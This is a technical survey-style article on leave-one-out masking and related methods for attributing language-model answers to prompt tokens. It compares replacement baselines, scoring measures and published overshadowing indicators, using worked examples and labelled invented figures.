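| Mask symbol | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Words written by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

None of the replacements affected the fine-tuned version much. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think this is because training on one narrow task makes a model less sensitive to style. People who mask prompts are usually studying a chat model, which is more like the instruction-tuned version.

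These figures probably overstate the problem for a leave-one-out sweep, which masks one token at a time. Improbable text also doesn't necessarily lead to a misleading answer. A model will find a symbol improbable if it has never had to predict it, and hiding some words makes the words that follow harder to predict even when nothing looks odd.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked six attribution methods by how few of each method's top-ranked tokens they had to replace to change the model's classification. With the fine-tuned version of the model, the ranking was much the same whatever they used as a replacement. With the instruction-tuned version, the rankings agreed closely only when another language model wrote the replacements, and which model wrote them made little difference. When they deleted tokens, substituted symbols or blocked attention instead, the choice of replacement affected which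 method looked best.

A mask symbol is probably not a clean baseline for a typical chat model. Words written by another model look more natural, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh told that model which classification to aim for, so its replacements push towards a different answer. This helps find words that could change the classification, but it is not the same as removing a word.

### Training a model to expect masks

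If masks cause trouble because they are unfamiliar to the model, one remedy is to fine-tune it on masked text. Madsen and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They left half of the examples in each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%, in each of the others.

One of their checks was to mask the whole input, which leaves only its length. A sensible model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning but reached that level after masked fine-tuning. They also compared the model's internal activations on masked text with those on masked validation examples. The masked text consistently counted as familiar only after masked fine-tuning, and even then there were exceptions on a few datasets at 100% masking.

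The method did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger of the two models sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks.

Masked fine-tuning has a drawback because it produces a different model. Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted to know why Qwen-Chat answered "Yoshua Bengio", and a retrained Qwen-Chat might not give that answer. The method therefore suits a developer who is willing to deploy the retrained model, but not an investigator who has to explain an existing one. It also doesn't carry over directly to generative models. Madsen and colleagues expect that training on randomly masked inputs could work there too, but leave this to future work.

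They mention that an easier option for instruction-tuned models is to explain the masks in the prompt. The investigator tells the model that the text may contain redacted information and puts the word "REDACTED" wherever something is missing. The unmasked run should include the same notice, so that the two runs differ only in the masking. Even then, the model may react to the redaction itself. Asked for "a famous REDACTED researcher", it might well ask what the missing word was, which would lower the probability of "Yoshua Bengio" for reasons unrelated to Africa.

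### Averaging over alternatives

An investigator can also replace the masked token with a word that could plausibly have been there. The result then depends heavily on which word is chosen, as these invented figures for "African" show. The last column gives the leave-one-out score "African" would get if the investigator used only that replacement.

| Word in the gap | Probability that this word fills the gap | Probability of "Yoshua Bengio" | Score for "African" |
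|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Canadian | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.69 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| African (the original) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Averaging over the alternatives takes the luck out of it. The investigator weights each one by how likely it is to fill the gap:

$$P(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{w \in V} P(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\; P(y \mid x_{i \to w})$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $P(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability that token $w$ fills the gap given the rest of the prompt, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in position $i$. In the example, the average is 0.41 and "African" scores about −0.02.

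That score is misleading on its own. If the model ignored the token in this position, every replacement would leave the probability near 0.40. "Chinese" cuts it to 0.05, so the model sometimes takes nationality into account. Anyone looking for an overshadowed condition should check the individual results as well as the average.

Kim and colleagues introduced this kind of averaging for text classifiers in 2020. They called it input marginalization and used BERT for the probabilities of what could fill the gap. They reported that it beat simpler replacements. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) then compared it with leave-one-out deletion on six measures and three datasets (film reviews, pairs of sentences and reading comprehension). The classifiers in that study were built on BERT, so the comparison is historical and covers a different type of model from today's chatbots.

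They found no good evidence that averaging helped. Averaging won on one measure and deletion (leave-one-out) won on another, but each of those measures alters text in the same way as the method that won on it. On the other four measures, averaging was no better than deletion. In one test, they removed the 10% of words that each method ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy, which should fall further if the words were important. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 74.6% with leave-one-out and to 76.2% with averaging.

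One reason Pham and colleagues give is that deleting a single word seldom disturbed these classifiers much, so a natural replacement had little to correct. Another of their experiments supports this. When they had BERT fill the gaps for LIME, which masks about half of the words at once, the rankings consistently improved on the tests that involved retraining, though not in agreement with words that people had highlighted. Together with the Gemma results, this suggests that natural replacements matter most when much of the prompt is missing.

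The other reason is a flaw in the averaging. When BERT gives the original word a very high probability, the average consists almost entirely of the original sentence, so the word's score is near zero. In a film review's phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a 98% chance of filling its own gap, and in "hot air balloons" it gives "hot" 99.97%. The scores of such words stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights.

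The ceiling is easy to derive for scores based on log-probabilities. The sum includes the original token $x_i$, so the average can't be lower than $P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\,P(y \mid x)$, and therefore

$$s_i \le \log \frac{1}{P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

A word predicted with 98% probability can't score above 0.02, however much the model relies on it. In the question about the African researcher, "machine" would probably score low for this reason, because "learning area" makes it easy to predict. The investigator wants to know what the model used, and it may well have used "machine", even if a predictable word adds little information. Leaving the original word out of the average removes the limit. Masking "machine learning" as a span should also raise it, since the rest of the question doesn't reveal the field.

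Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the same averaging to generative models without BERT, and use the average in the ordinary leave-one-out score. This is difficult because a generative model predicts each word from the words before it. It can estimate which word follows "Who is a famous", but not directly which word fits between that and "researcher in machine learning area?".

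Bayes' rule solves this. If $a$ is the text before the gap and $b$ is the rest of the prompt after it, then

$$P(w \mid a, b) = \frac{P(w \mid a)\,P(b \mid a, w)}{\sum_{w' \in V} P(w' \mid a)\,P(b \mid a, w')}$$

Every term on the right is a forward prediction. For example, "person" may be more likely than "American" to follow "Who is a famous". But "researcher in machine learning area?" is very unlikely to follow "person", so "person" gets little weight.

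The replacements are then fairly probable under the model being studied, and every token keeps its position. But the method needs the model's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which are easy to get from a model run locally but not through a chatbot or a company's interface. Chat training also tends to focus on the replies, so a chat model's estimates of what users write may be poor.

The full sum also takes many runs, about 2.2 million for an 11-token question if the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Pham and colleagues kept only the ten most likely words, which covered 81–92% of the probability on average. Doing the same here would take about 110 runs.

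The sum still includes the original token, so the scores of predictable words have the same upper limit as before. Shilpika and colleagues also report the entropy of each gap, which measures how uncertain the model is about what belongs there. When the entropy is low, readers can at least see that a low score may only reflect predictability. Shilpika and colleagues have applied the method to eight models and seven prompts, which is too few to tell whether it finds influential tokens better than deletion does.

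### Blurring a word

Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the investigator can change slightly. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add random noise to these embeddings. They first find the most noise each token can take before the model's answer changes. They then add the smallest of these amounts to one token at a time and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Keeping the noise small is meant to keep the input close to the kind of input the model was trained on.

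The Noiser paper compares its method with nine others, including masking one part of the prompt at a time, on six generative models and three tasks. Noiser beat one-at-a-time masking on the paper's measure of faithfulness in all 18 combinations of model and task. However, that measure hides parts of the embeddings in proportion to their scores, which may favour a method that also disturbs embeddings. With a little noise added, "African" still means "African" to the model, so Noiser's score reflects how sensitive the answer is to the word, not what the model would have answered without it.

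### Blocking attention to a word

With access to a model's internals, an investigator can leave the text alone and stop other tokens from drawing on "African". In a transformer, each attention head gives every available token $j$ a raw score $z_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Setting the raw attention score of "African" to minus infinity makes its weight zero. The weights must still add up to one, so the others grow. If "African" had 20% of a head's attention, every other token's weight rises by a quarter.

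The result depends heavily on when the blocking starts. As the model processes the prompt, "researcher" takes in information from "African", and the program stores the result for later tokens to use. The stored version of "researcher" may then represent an African researcher. If the investigator blocks "African" only after the model has processed the prompt, the answer can still draw on "researcher" and the words after it. A score near zero could therefore mean that the model did not use "African", or that later tokens had already taken in its information. Confusing the two would badly mislead someone looking for an overshadowed condition.

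Zhou and colleagues found a lot of this leakage. They gave Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B long lists of facts in which later entries replaced some of the earlier ones, then analysed the answers to 373 questions. Blocking the outdated records after the models had processed the list cut the number of answers that quoted them from 297 to 148 for one model and from 242 to 96 for the other. Only deleting the records and recomputing the rest removed the quotations altogether, so the models were not just reciting facts from their training. In Qwen, later tokens may not be the only route for the leakage, because some layers carry forward a running summary that the block doesn't affect.

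Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows more directly that later tokens had absorbed the content. They gave three models 600 short histories. In one, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and an update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The models had to say who employed the creator according to the earlier records. Zhou and colleagues blocked the old record about the creator, so the models could no longer look up his name there. They then either recomputed all the later tokens with the record hidden, or closed the gap by shifting the later tokens' positions without otherwise recomputing them.

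| Model | Full access | Old records blocked | Blocked, later tokens recomputed | Blocked, gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Blocking alone lowered the models' accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points. Recomputing the later tokens lowered it by another 20 to 41 points, so those tokens must have held much of the hidden information. Some of the remaining correct answers come from training, since the models got 15–41% of these questions right with no history. Closing the gap in positions made almost no difference, which suggests that the shift in position is one of deletion's smaller side effects.

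The information had also spread far into the tokens that followed. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed only the first 30% of the tokens after the first blocked record, accuracy stayed at 75–84%, so recomputing just the next few words can't fix the problem.

Blocking can also leave the remaining text referring to something the model can no longer reach. In a third test, a later record gave a new quantity and told the model to take the unit from an earlier record. With the earlier record blocked, two Gemma models hit the length limit in 117 of 120 answers. Most of these 117 began with the correct quantity, but all of them later included phrases such as "Wait" or "re-read". Deleting the earlier record would also leave the later one referring to missing text.

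To measure the full influence of "African", the investigator has to block it while the model processes the prompt, so that "researcher" and all later tokens never receive its information. The stored computation for "Who is a famous" remains valid, but the model has to recompute the rest. Blocking "African" only at the answer stage takes less computation and measures only the word's direct influence on the answer. Comparing the two scores roughly shows how much of its influence passed through later tokens.

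## How the change in the answer is scored

The leave-one-out scores in the previous sections measure the change in the log-probability of one fixed answer. An investigator could instead track a single token of the answer, compare the answer with a rival answer, or compare the model's whole next-token distributions or the texts it writes. These measures can rank the same words differently, and a measure that finds the words that drove an answer may be poor at finding a word that the model wrongly ignored.

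### Five measures of change

The leave-one-out score for a whole answer is the sum of the drops in log-probability of its tokens. A long answer often repeats parts of the question, so it helps to look at these drops separately. Suppose the model replies "A famous African researcher in machine learning is Yoshua Bengio." If masking "African" in the prompt cuts the probability of "African" in the reply from 0.90 to 0.01, that token adds 4.50 to the score. The word would look like a major reason for the answer, even though the model had merely repeated it.

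Scoring only a single answer token, such as "Yoshua", avoids this. But the reply still contains "African" before the name, so the model can read the word there even when the investigator masks it in the prompt. The simplest remedy is to ask for the name only.

An investigator can score a single answer token by its probability, its log-probability or its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Nguyen compared the three using gradients and found that they ranked the prompt's tokens quite differently, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The choice matters less with masking, because the answer's original probability is the same whichever word is masked. Probability and log-probability therefore always give the same ranking. Logits can give a different ranking, because masking a word may lower the logits of all outputs equally and leave every probability unchanged.

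Comparing the answer with a rival means tracking the gap between two outputs at the same position. If $a$ is the token the model gave and $b$ is the alternative, the score is

$$c_i = \log \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(a \mid x_{\setminus i})}{P(b \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

Each logarithm equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. A positive score means the word made $a$ more likely relative to $b$, and a negative score means the reverse.

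An investigator who doesn't want to pick out any particular output can compare the whole distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_i = \sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x) \log \frac{P(v \mid x)}{P(v \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

This score is zero if masking changes nothing and, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes, it can't be negative. It therefore measures how much a word mattered to the next token, but not which output the word supported.

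When a company's interface returns only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model write a new answer to the masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. One measure represents each answer as a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Another uses BART, a separate language model, to estimate how probable the original answer is given the new one.

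Text similarity can miss or understate the effect of masking. If a model always writes its most likely answer, a fall in that answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 doesn't change the text. A switch from "Yoshua Bengio" to "Yann LeCun" might count as a small change because both are machine-learning researchers. For short answers, sampling many replies and counting how often the original answer appears may work better. With 100 replies, the standard error on a probability of 0.40 is about 0.05.

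A new set of invented figures for the African-researcher question shows how the measures can give conflicting results. The figures cover the first token of the answer, with each first name treated as one token. The alternative first token is "Moustapha", for the Senegalese researcher Moustapha Cissé. The KL column combines all other possible tokens into a single outcome.

| Masked text | P("Yoshua") | P("Moustapha") | P(anything else) | Drop in log-probability of "Yoshua" | Change in "Yoshua" against "Moustapha" | KL divergence |
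|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| machine learning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| famous | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.625 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| African | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −1.83 | 0.09 |

Ranked by absolute score, "African" comes last by log-probability, second by KL divergence and first by the comparison with "Moustapha". The comparison is the most informative here. It shows that "African" made a correct answer five times as likely as it was with the masked prompt, which the log-probability of "Yoshua" barely reflects. The model therefore gave the word some weight, but too little.

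### Choosing the target and the alternative

The choice of alternative determines what the score measures. If the alternative were "Geoffrey" (for Geoffrey Hinton, who is British-Canadian) instead of "Moustapha", "machine learning" would probably score close to zero, since it supports both "Geoffrey" and the model's answer. The investigator would learn why the model preferred one famous non-African researcher to another, which would not explain the error.

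Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, developed a procedure for choosing the two tokens whose logits are compared. They studied failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, covering instruction-following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. Their method traces the logit difference backwards through the network instead of masking words, but masking requires the same choices.

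In one case, a user asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, with no commas. The model begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. The target token is the comma, and the contrast token is "and".

The target is the earliest token at which the answer goes wrong. Later tokens partly follow from that mistake, so they are less useful for finding its cause. Four language models each proposed a target, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported agreement, at least two models chose exactly the same token in 56–74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87–89%.

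For the contrast token, they take the highest-ranked of the model's ten most likely outputs at that point that would put the answer back on a correct path. If there is none, they try the top ten of a stronger model, and if that fails too, they choose a token by hand. They also require the target's logit to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the target at least 2.7 times as likely. The margin is partly a precaution against rounding, because lower numerical precision can shift the difference by up to about 0.5.

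These requirements excluded most failures, leaving usable pairs for 17% of the agent tasks, about 20% of the instruction-following and coding failures, and 41% of the mathematics failures. The most common reason for exclusion on every benchmark except coding was the lack of a suitable contrast token. The findings therefore describe errors with a clear turning point and an obvious correction, which may not be typical.

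The exact choice of contrast token seems to make only a modest difference. Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible contrast tokens in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. But the sample is small, and all the alternatives were meant to be plausible corrections. A contrast like "Geoffrey" could easily change the results more.

The pair is also specific to a particular run of the model. When Tan and colleagues turned on written reasoning for 21 instruction-following failures, the pair changed in four, and in another the model never stopped writing.

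Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, choose the two tokens automatically. They mask each prompt token in turn and treat the output with the best average rank as the model's default answer. The alternative is the output whose rank improves most when they mask the parts of the prompt that supposedly overshadow it. This takes much less human work, but the method doesn't check that the alternative is true or even meaningful. In a made-up example about "psionic wave emitters", the two tokens were "Wave" and "E". "E" is only the beginning of a longer word, so it is hard to tell what answer it stood for.

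### The overshadowing score

Zhang, Li and colleagues designed a score specifically to find overshadowed conditions. It needs neither a target nor a contrast token, because it combines the changes in many possible outputs. With $X$ for the full prompt and $X'$ for the masked one, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record its next-token distributions.
2. For each prompt, keep only the outputs with at least 0.01 times the probability of the most likely output. This gives two lists, $V_{top}(X)$ and $V_{top}(X')$.
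3. For every output $y$ on both lists, calculate the relative pointwise mutual information (R-PMI):

$$\text{R-PMI}(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid X)}{p(y \mid X')}$$

4. Add up the negative values, counting positive ones as zero.
5. Add a term for "escaping" tokens, which are on the list for the full prompt but not on the list for the masked one.

For example, in the row for "African" in the table above, the most likely output has a probability of 0.40 with the full prompt and 0.50 with the masked one, so the cut-offs are 0.004 and 0.005. "Yoshua" has an R-PMI of log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. "Moustapha" has log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61, which is positive and counts as zero. Suppose the other half of the probability is spread over 50 names, each falling from 0.0100 to 0.0096. Their values are slightly positive and also count as zero, so the sum is −0.22.

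The KL divergence uses the same logarithms, but it weights each by the output's probability and keeps the positive ones. Without the weights, unlikely outputs can count as much as likely ones. A name whose probability rises from 0.006 to 0.008 contributes −0.29, which is larger in magnitude than the contribution from "Yoshua" when it rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

The escaping term is

$$\text{ERM} = \sum_{y \in V_{esc}} \Bigl(\log p(y \mid X) - \min_{y_j \in S} \log p(y_j \mid X')\Bigr)$$

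where $V_{esc}$ is the set of escaping tokens and $S$ is the set of outputs with a negative R-PMI. ERM stands for "escaping rewarding mechanism". The final indicator is the sum from step 4 plus this term.

Zhang, Li and colleagues call the term a positive reward, but it can be negative. Suppose one of the 50 names is "Timnit", for the Ethiopian-born researcher Timnit Gebru, and masking "African" lowers its probability from 0.010 to 0.001. This is below the cut-off of 0.005, so "Timnit" is an escaping token. "Yoshua" is the only output in $S$, and the reward is log 0.010 − log 0.50 = −3.91. The indicator is then −0.22 − 3.91, or about −4.14 when calculated from unrounded values.

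Now suppose that another of the names has a probability of 0.005 with the full prompt and 0.006 with the masked one. It adds −0.18 to the sum and becomes the least likely member of $S$, which changes the reward to log 0.010 − log 0.006 = 0.51. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in one name's probability has changed the indicator from negative to positive, at about 0.11.

Real distributions usually contain many unlikely outputs, so $S$ will often include one near the cut-off, and the reward will then usually be positive. But the formula remains sensitive to whichever output is least likely. It is undefined if there are escaping tokens and no output has a negative R-PMI. It also leaves out any output that becomes plausible only after masking. For example, masking "machine learning" might make the names of famous chemists plausible, but they would not affect the indicator.

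### Which sign means overshadowing

According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, a negative indicator means that the model generalised properly, while a positive one means that the masked token was overshadowed. This interpretation seems to conflict with their formulas.

If the model had ignored "African" completely, masking it would change nothing, so every R-PMI would be zero, there would be no escaping tokens, and the indicator would be zero. The clearest possible case of overshadowing would therefore get the same score as a word like "is" if masking that word had no effect.

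The reward for escaping tokens also conflicts with the sign rule. "Timnit" is on the list only when "African" is in the prompt, which is evidence that "African" had some effect. That should count against overshadowing, yet a positive reward moves the indicator towards the side that is supposed to mean overshadowing. The preprint describes the reward as representing "whether the escaping effect wins over the overshadowing effect", which suggests that a positive total should count against overshadowing. The published version drops that phrase but keeps the formulas and the sign rule, so the inconsistency remains.

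The sign rule probably comes from *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same people. In that paper, a high score also meant overshadowing, but a penalty for escaping tokens lowered the score. The 2025 paper changed the penalty to a reward and apparently did not reverse the interpretation.

The earlier paper has an inconsistency of its own. It scores each output with

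$$-\log\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p(y \mid X')}{p(y \mid X)}\right)$$

and replaces negative values with zero. The stated purpose is to give a score of zero to the "good cases", in which masking makes an output less likely. But an output that falls from 0.10 to 0.02 gets −log 0.6 = 0.51, which stays in the total, while one that rises from 0.40 to 0.50 gets −0.12, which becomes zero. The formula removes the wrong cases.

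Huang and colleagues use a simpler score and read it the other way round. They delete each token in turn, take the model's $k$ most likely outputs for both prompts, and add up the negative R-PMI values of the outputs on both lists. They leave out the escaping term and select the token with the lowest sum. Their reasoning is that deleting the overshadowed token most strongly exposes the model's bias towards the dominant answer. (The formula in their main text has the full prompt both above and below the line, which would make every score zero. The appendix has the correct version.)

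This rule is consistent with the meaning of a negative R-PMI, which is that the output is more likely under the masked prompt than under the full one. It would also work on the Bengio example if "African" were the only word whose removal made other outputs more likely. But every sum is zero or less, so a completely ignored token gets the highest possible value, and the rule would select it only if every other token also scored zero. The rule finds a word that made other outputs less likely, so it suits a condition that has too little influence but not one that has none.

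A token can also have the lowest sum because masking it changes many outputs. In the table, masking "famous" raises the total probability of all outputs other than the two named researchers from 0.50 to 0.625. If these outputs are 50 names that each rise from 0.0100 to 0.0125, and $k$ is large enough to include them, they contribute −0.22 each, or −11.2 in total. The sum for "African" is only −0.22, so the rule would select "famous".

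Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether their indicator predicts a model's errors. Across seven tasks and two models, its accuracy was between 18% and 53%, while asking the models whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give was at most 5% accurate. These figures are hard to interpret. On the proverb task, for example, always predicting an error would have been right about 71% of the time for Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, because that is how often it was wrong with ordinary decoding. The indicator's accuracy was 36%. Perhaps a correct prediction also had to identify the particular wrong answer, which would be much harder. The results also don't show which sign the calculations used.

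Anyone using the indicator should therefore first test it on prompts where the ignored word is known, and choose the sign and threshold from the results. Without such a test, the indicator is harder to interpret than the comparison with a named alternative.

### Why a small change is ambiguous

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* starts from the fact that removing an overshadowed condition barely changes the model's output distribution. The condition therefore gets a small score, but so do irrelevant words and redundant clues.

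| Reason for the small change | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The word is irrelevant | "is" in the African-researcher question | Ask whether the correct answer depends on the word |
| The word is redundant | "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt that also mentions the capital of France | Mask both clues together |
| The model wrongly ignored the word | "African" | Change the word so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer does |

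The investigator can tell an ignored word from an irrelevant one by replacing the word instead of hiding it. Replacing "African" with "Japanese" changes who counts as a correct answer, so a model that still answers "Yoshua Bengio" is ignoring the nationality, at least in this question. "Canadian" would be a bad replacement because Bengio is Canadian, and a model that ignores nationality would still give a correct answer.

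If the model did ignore "African", removing "machine learning" from the question can show whether that phrase was responsible. The investigator measures the effect of "African" again by comparing "Who is a famous African researcher?" with "Who is a famous researcher?" If "African" now makes the model much more likely to name African researchers, "machine learning" was probably suppressing its effect. If "African" still has no effect, the model may have learned too little about any African researcher to name one.

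Redundant clues also gain influence when the investigator masks their duplicates, so this check could confuse them with competing clues. Comparing the answers that the clues support should distinguish the two cases. "Eiffel Tower" and "capital of France" both support "Paris", whereas "African" and "machine learning" support different people.

The chosen measure can miss a large change. Masking "African" lowered the log-probability of "Yoshua" less than masking "famous" did, even though "African" had made "Moustapha" five times as likely. So it is worth checking a second measure before treating a word as unused.

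A model can also break an instruction that had a large effect on it. In one case from Tan and colleagues, the user asks for two names for a tonic, each in double angular brackets, and tells the model to repeat the request before answering. After repeating it, the model should have started its answer with an opening pair of brackets, but it wrote "First", as if to repeat the request again. The brackets in the prompt had pushed the model strongly towards the correct token, but the word "First" in the prompt had pushed harder against it. A search for small scores would have missed the broken instruction.

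Other errors may have no useful explanation in the prompt. In another output from the same study, the model correctly began 1.0175 to the power of 20 with "1.4", but then wrote 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues couldn't explain this error from the input tokens and suspect that explaining it would take a neuron-level analysis of the calculation. Masking tokens one at a time would still give every token in the problem a score, but the token with the highest score would not necessarily be the cause of the mistake.

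## Choosing named entities as the candidates

The measures in the previous section work with any candidate set. An investigator who expects the answer to depend on people, places or organisations can use an entity tagger to choose the candidates. This takes far fewer runs than masking every token in turn, but a word that the tagger doesn't return never gets a score.

### From tagged words to a ranking

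Consider this invented prompt, which has 45 tokens if each word and punctuation mark is one token:

> Maria Keller joined Northgate Bank in Zurich in 2019. Keller led its Geneva office until the bank closed it in 2023. She then moved to Alpine Trust, which is also in Zurich. Which company does Maria Keller work for now?

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the entity tagger on the prompt. It labels each word as part of a person's name, part of a place name and so on, or as no name at all.
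2. Merge neighbouring words of the same name into a span, so that "Maria" and "Keller" become one candidate, and find the model's tokens that cover it.
3. Link the spans that refer to the same entity, such as "Maria Keller" and "Keller".
4. Mask one entity everywhere it occurs.
5. Compute its leave-one-out score as in a full sweep.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other entities, and rank them.

Merging can wrongly join two adjacent names of the same type. To prevent this, the data format of CoNLL's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, a 2003 competition for entity taggers, has a special label for the first word of the second name.

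A tagger that recognises dates would find ten spans in the Keller prompt. Linking the spans that refer to the same entity reduces these to seven entities: Maria Keller, Northgate Bank, Zurich, Geneva, Alpine Trust, 2019 and 2023. Ranking them takes eight runs, including the unmasked one, while a full token sweep takes 46. If dates are excluded, the ranking takes six. The saving is usually larger in long documents, because each entity needs only one run however often the text mentions it.

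Linking mentions of the same entity is the hardest step to automate. The Linguistic Data Consortium's annotation guidelines divide mentions into names ("Joe Smith"), common-noun phrases ("the guy wearing a blue shirt") and pronouns ("he"). Most entity taggers return only the names. Comparing spellings is enough to link "Keller" to "Maria Keller", but "She" and "the bank" require a separate program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to.

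If the two mentions of Zurich weren't linked, masking only one could understate its influence because the model could still use the other, as happened with the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. Masking both together solves this for repeated names, but not for different names that point to the same answer.

Suppose the model gives "Alpine Trust" a probability of 0.90. Masking that name might lower the probability to 0.002, for a score of 6.11, mostly because the model can no longer copy the answer from the prompt. Replacing every mention of Maria Keller with "Person A" might lower it only to 0.88, for a score of 0.02, even though the question is about her. The model can answer without her name as long as the prompt uses the replacement consistently.

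### Why names are plausible candidates

Many questions ask for a fact about a particular person, place or thing, and models seem to look up such facts by subject. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which models gathered information about a name at its last token. For the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, the last token was "le", the final piece of "Needle". A model that has read only "Space" can't yet retrieve facts about Seattle, because the next word might be "Jam" or "Station".

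In experiments on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, both now old models, researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the current token and its neighbours from the model's internal state at each layer. The classifiers' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name, but not at other kinds of token. After this drop, the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" no longer clearly encoded either word, perhaps because the model had replaced them with a representation of the films.

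This supports masking a whole name at once more than it supports masking only names, because Feucht and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary words that the tokeniser splits, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". They also tried to use the pattern to find the model's own units, but this recovered less than 2% of the multi-token names that the tagger spaCy found in Llama 2, and almost none in Llama 3, so it can't yet replace a tagger. They tested only names that the models knew, and the pattern may not hold for an unknown person like Maria Keller.

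More recent work suggests that a model can identify a person without reproducing the name exactly. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts that contained one of 100 famous names and asked for the name back. It then stopped the surrounding words from drawing on the name, but left the name accessible to the position that produces the answer. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". Someone tracking only the probability of "Orwell" would record a large drop, even though the model had identified the right person.

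In another test, He and colleagues cut the answer position off from the name but left the surrounding words alone, and the model almost always failed. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein", or a fitting description after other names, produced many more correct answers, although most answers were still wrong. An incorrect description or the vague "a human" made little difference. The fitting descriptions had evidently absorbed some information about the names, as later tokens did when Zhou and colleagues blocked outdated records.

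Even in a simple factual question, the answer depends on more than the name. In "What is the capital of France?", "France" identifies the subject and "capital" determines which fact to retrieve, but an entity tagger would normally return only "France".

### What a placeholder keeps

A typed placeholder replaces a name with its category, such as PERSON or ORGANISATION. It keeps the sentence's grammar and shows what kind of thing is missing. The model can no longer use what it knows about the name, or any hints in the name itself, such as that Maria is probably a woman.

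Replacing every person's name with the same label can hide who is who. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, give the example of a question about whether John Smith supported a proposal. The reply is "John said that Mary Johnson was responsible." With a generic label, this becomes "PERSON said that PERSON was responsible", which no longer shows whether John blamed himself or someone else. Numbered labels, such as PERSON 1 and PERSON 2, distinguish the two people and link John to the man in the question.

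Sage and Greco compared the two kinds of label in a contest task about political interviews. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-base model classified a US president's replies as clear, ambivalent or an open refusal to give the information. They trained it three times on each version of the text and tested it on 308 question-and-answer pairs. Macro-F1 is the average of the three classes' accuracy scores, which account for both false alarms and misses.

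| People's names in the text | Macro-F1 (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.585 ± 0.013 |
| One generic label | 0.570 ± 0.006 |
| Numbered labels | 0.566 ± 0.016 |

The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so there is no sign that numbering helped. The experiment also tested what a classifier could learn from masked text, not which words drove a particular answer. It masked only people's names, and Sage and Greco warn that tagging and matching errors may have removed useful cues.

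Numbering mattered much more in an older experiment, in which a model had to match names across two texts. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, trained a small neural network to judge whether evidence from Wikipedia supported a claim. Its accuracy was 83.4% with the original text, 75.3% with names and numbers deleted, 76.2% with plain type labels in their place and 82.3% with numbered labels. Plain labels, which showed only that both texts mentioned an organisation, hardly helped. Numbered labels also showed that it was the same organisation, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Judging whether a politician dodged a question probably depends much less on matching names.

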